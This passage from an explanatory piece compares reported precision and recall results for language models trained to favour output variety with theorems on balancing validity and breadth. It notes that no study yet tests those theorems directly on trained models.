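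*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to measuring the theory's two goals. It reports precision, roughly the share of outputs that resemble real text, and recall, roughly how much of the variety in real text the model reaches. Strauss and colleagues define precision and recall as limits over an infinite run, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Training a billion-parameter model with an objective that favours recall raised recall from 36.6 to 43.3 on short programs for maths problems, but lowered precision from 42.0 to 29.8. On stories, it raised recall from 8.9 to 9.3 and precision from 81.4 to 85.5.

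None of these results refutes the theorems, which describe the best that any generator can guarantee. A model far from that optimum can improve or worsen on both measures at once. For the same reason, a model that becomes more accurate and less varied does not confirm the theorems, since narrow training data or a reward used in training could produce the same pattern.

No known study tests the theorems directly on trained language models. A test would need a target language that the experimenters know completely, candidates with and without tell-tales, and networks trained on increasing numbers of examples. According to the theory, combining breadth with validity should be harder without tell-tales. The experiments above instead vary post-training and decoding, and they mostly measure wrong answers to maths and coding problems, not how often the most capable current models invent facts.
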